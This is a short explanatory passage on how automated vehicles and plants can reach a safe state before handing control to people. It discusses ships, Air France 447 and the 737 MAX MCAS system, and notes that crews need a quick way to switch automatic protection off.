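Some machines can reach a safe state without a person taking over. A driverless car can pull over and stop, a small drone can land, and a chemical plant can often shut down. The operator can then work out what happened without time pressure.

Whether it is safe to stop depends on the surroundings. A car is fairly safe stopped on the hard shoulder but may cause a crash if it stops in the fast lane. A ship can usually wait in open water, but in a narrow channel it may drift aground or block other vessels. Zhang and colleagues describe remote operators as the people who return a ship to a safe state when its own system cannot resolve an unexpected situation. If the ship could first slow down and hold its position, the operators would have time to learn where the other vessels were.

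Aircraft can't pull over and stop as a car can. An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air, and it burns fuel the whole time. Even an automatic landing takes many minutes and needs working sensors and a suitable runway. The nearest thing to a safe state in cruise is stable flight, which is temporary but can give the crew time to think.

On Air France Flight 447, a computer could in principle have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, holding a suitable pitch and thrust instead of handing full control to the pilots at once. It would have had to detect that the airspeed readings were wrong, which is difficult when two false readings agree.

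Automatic protection can also cause an emergency, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX when it acted on a false sensor reading. A system that acts without waiting for the crew has to be able to detect unreliable data, and the crew need a quick way to switch it off.
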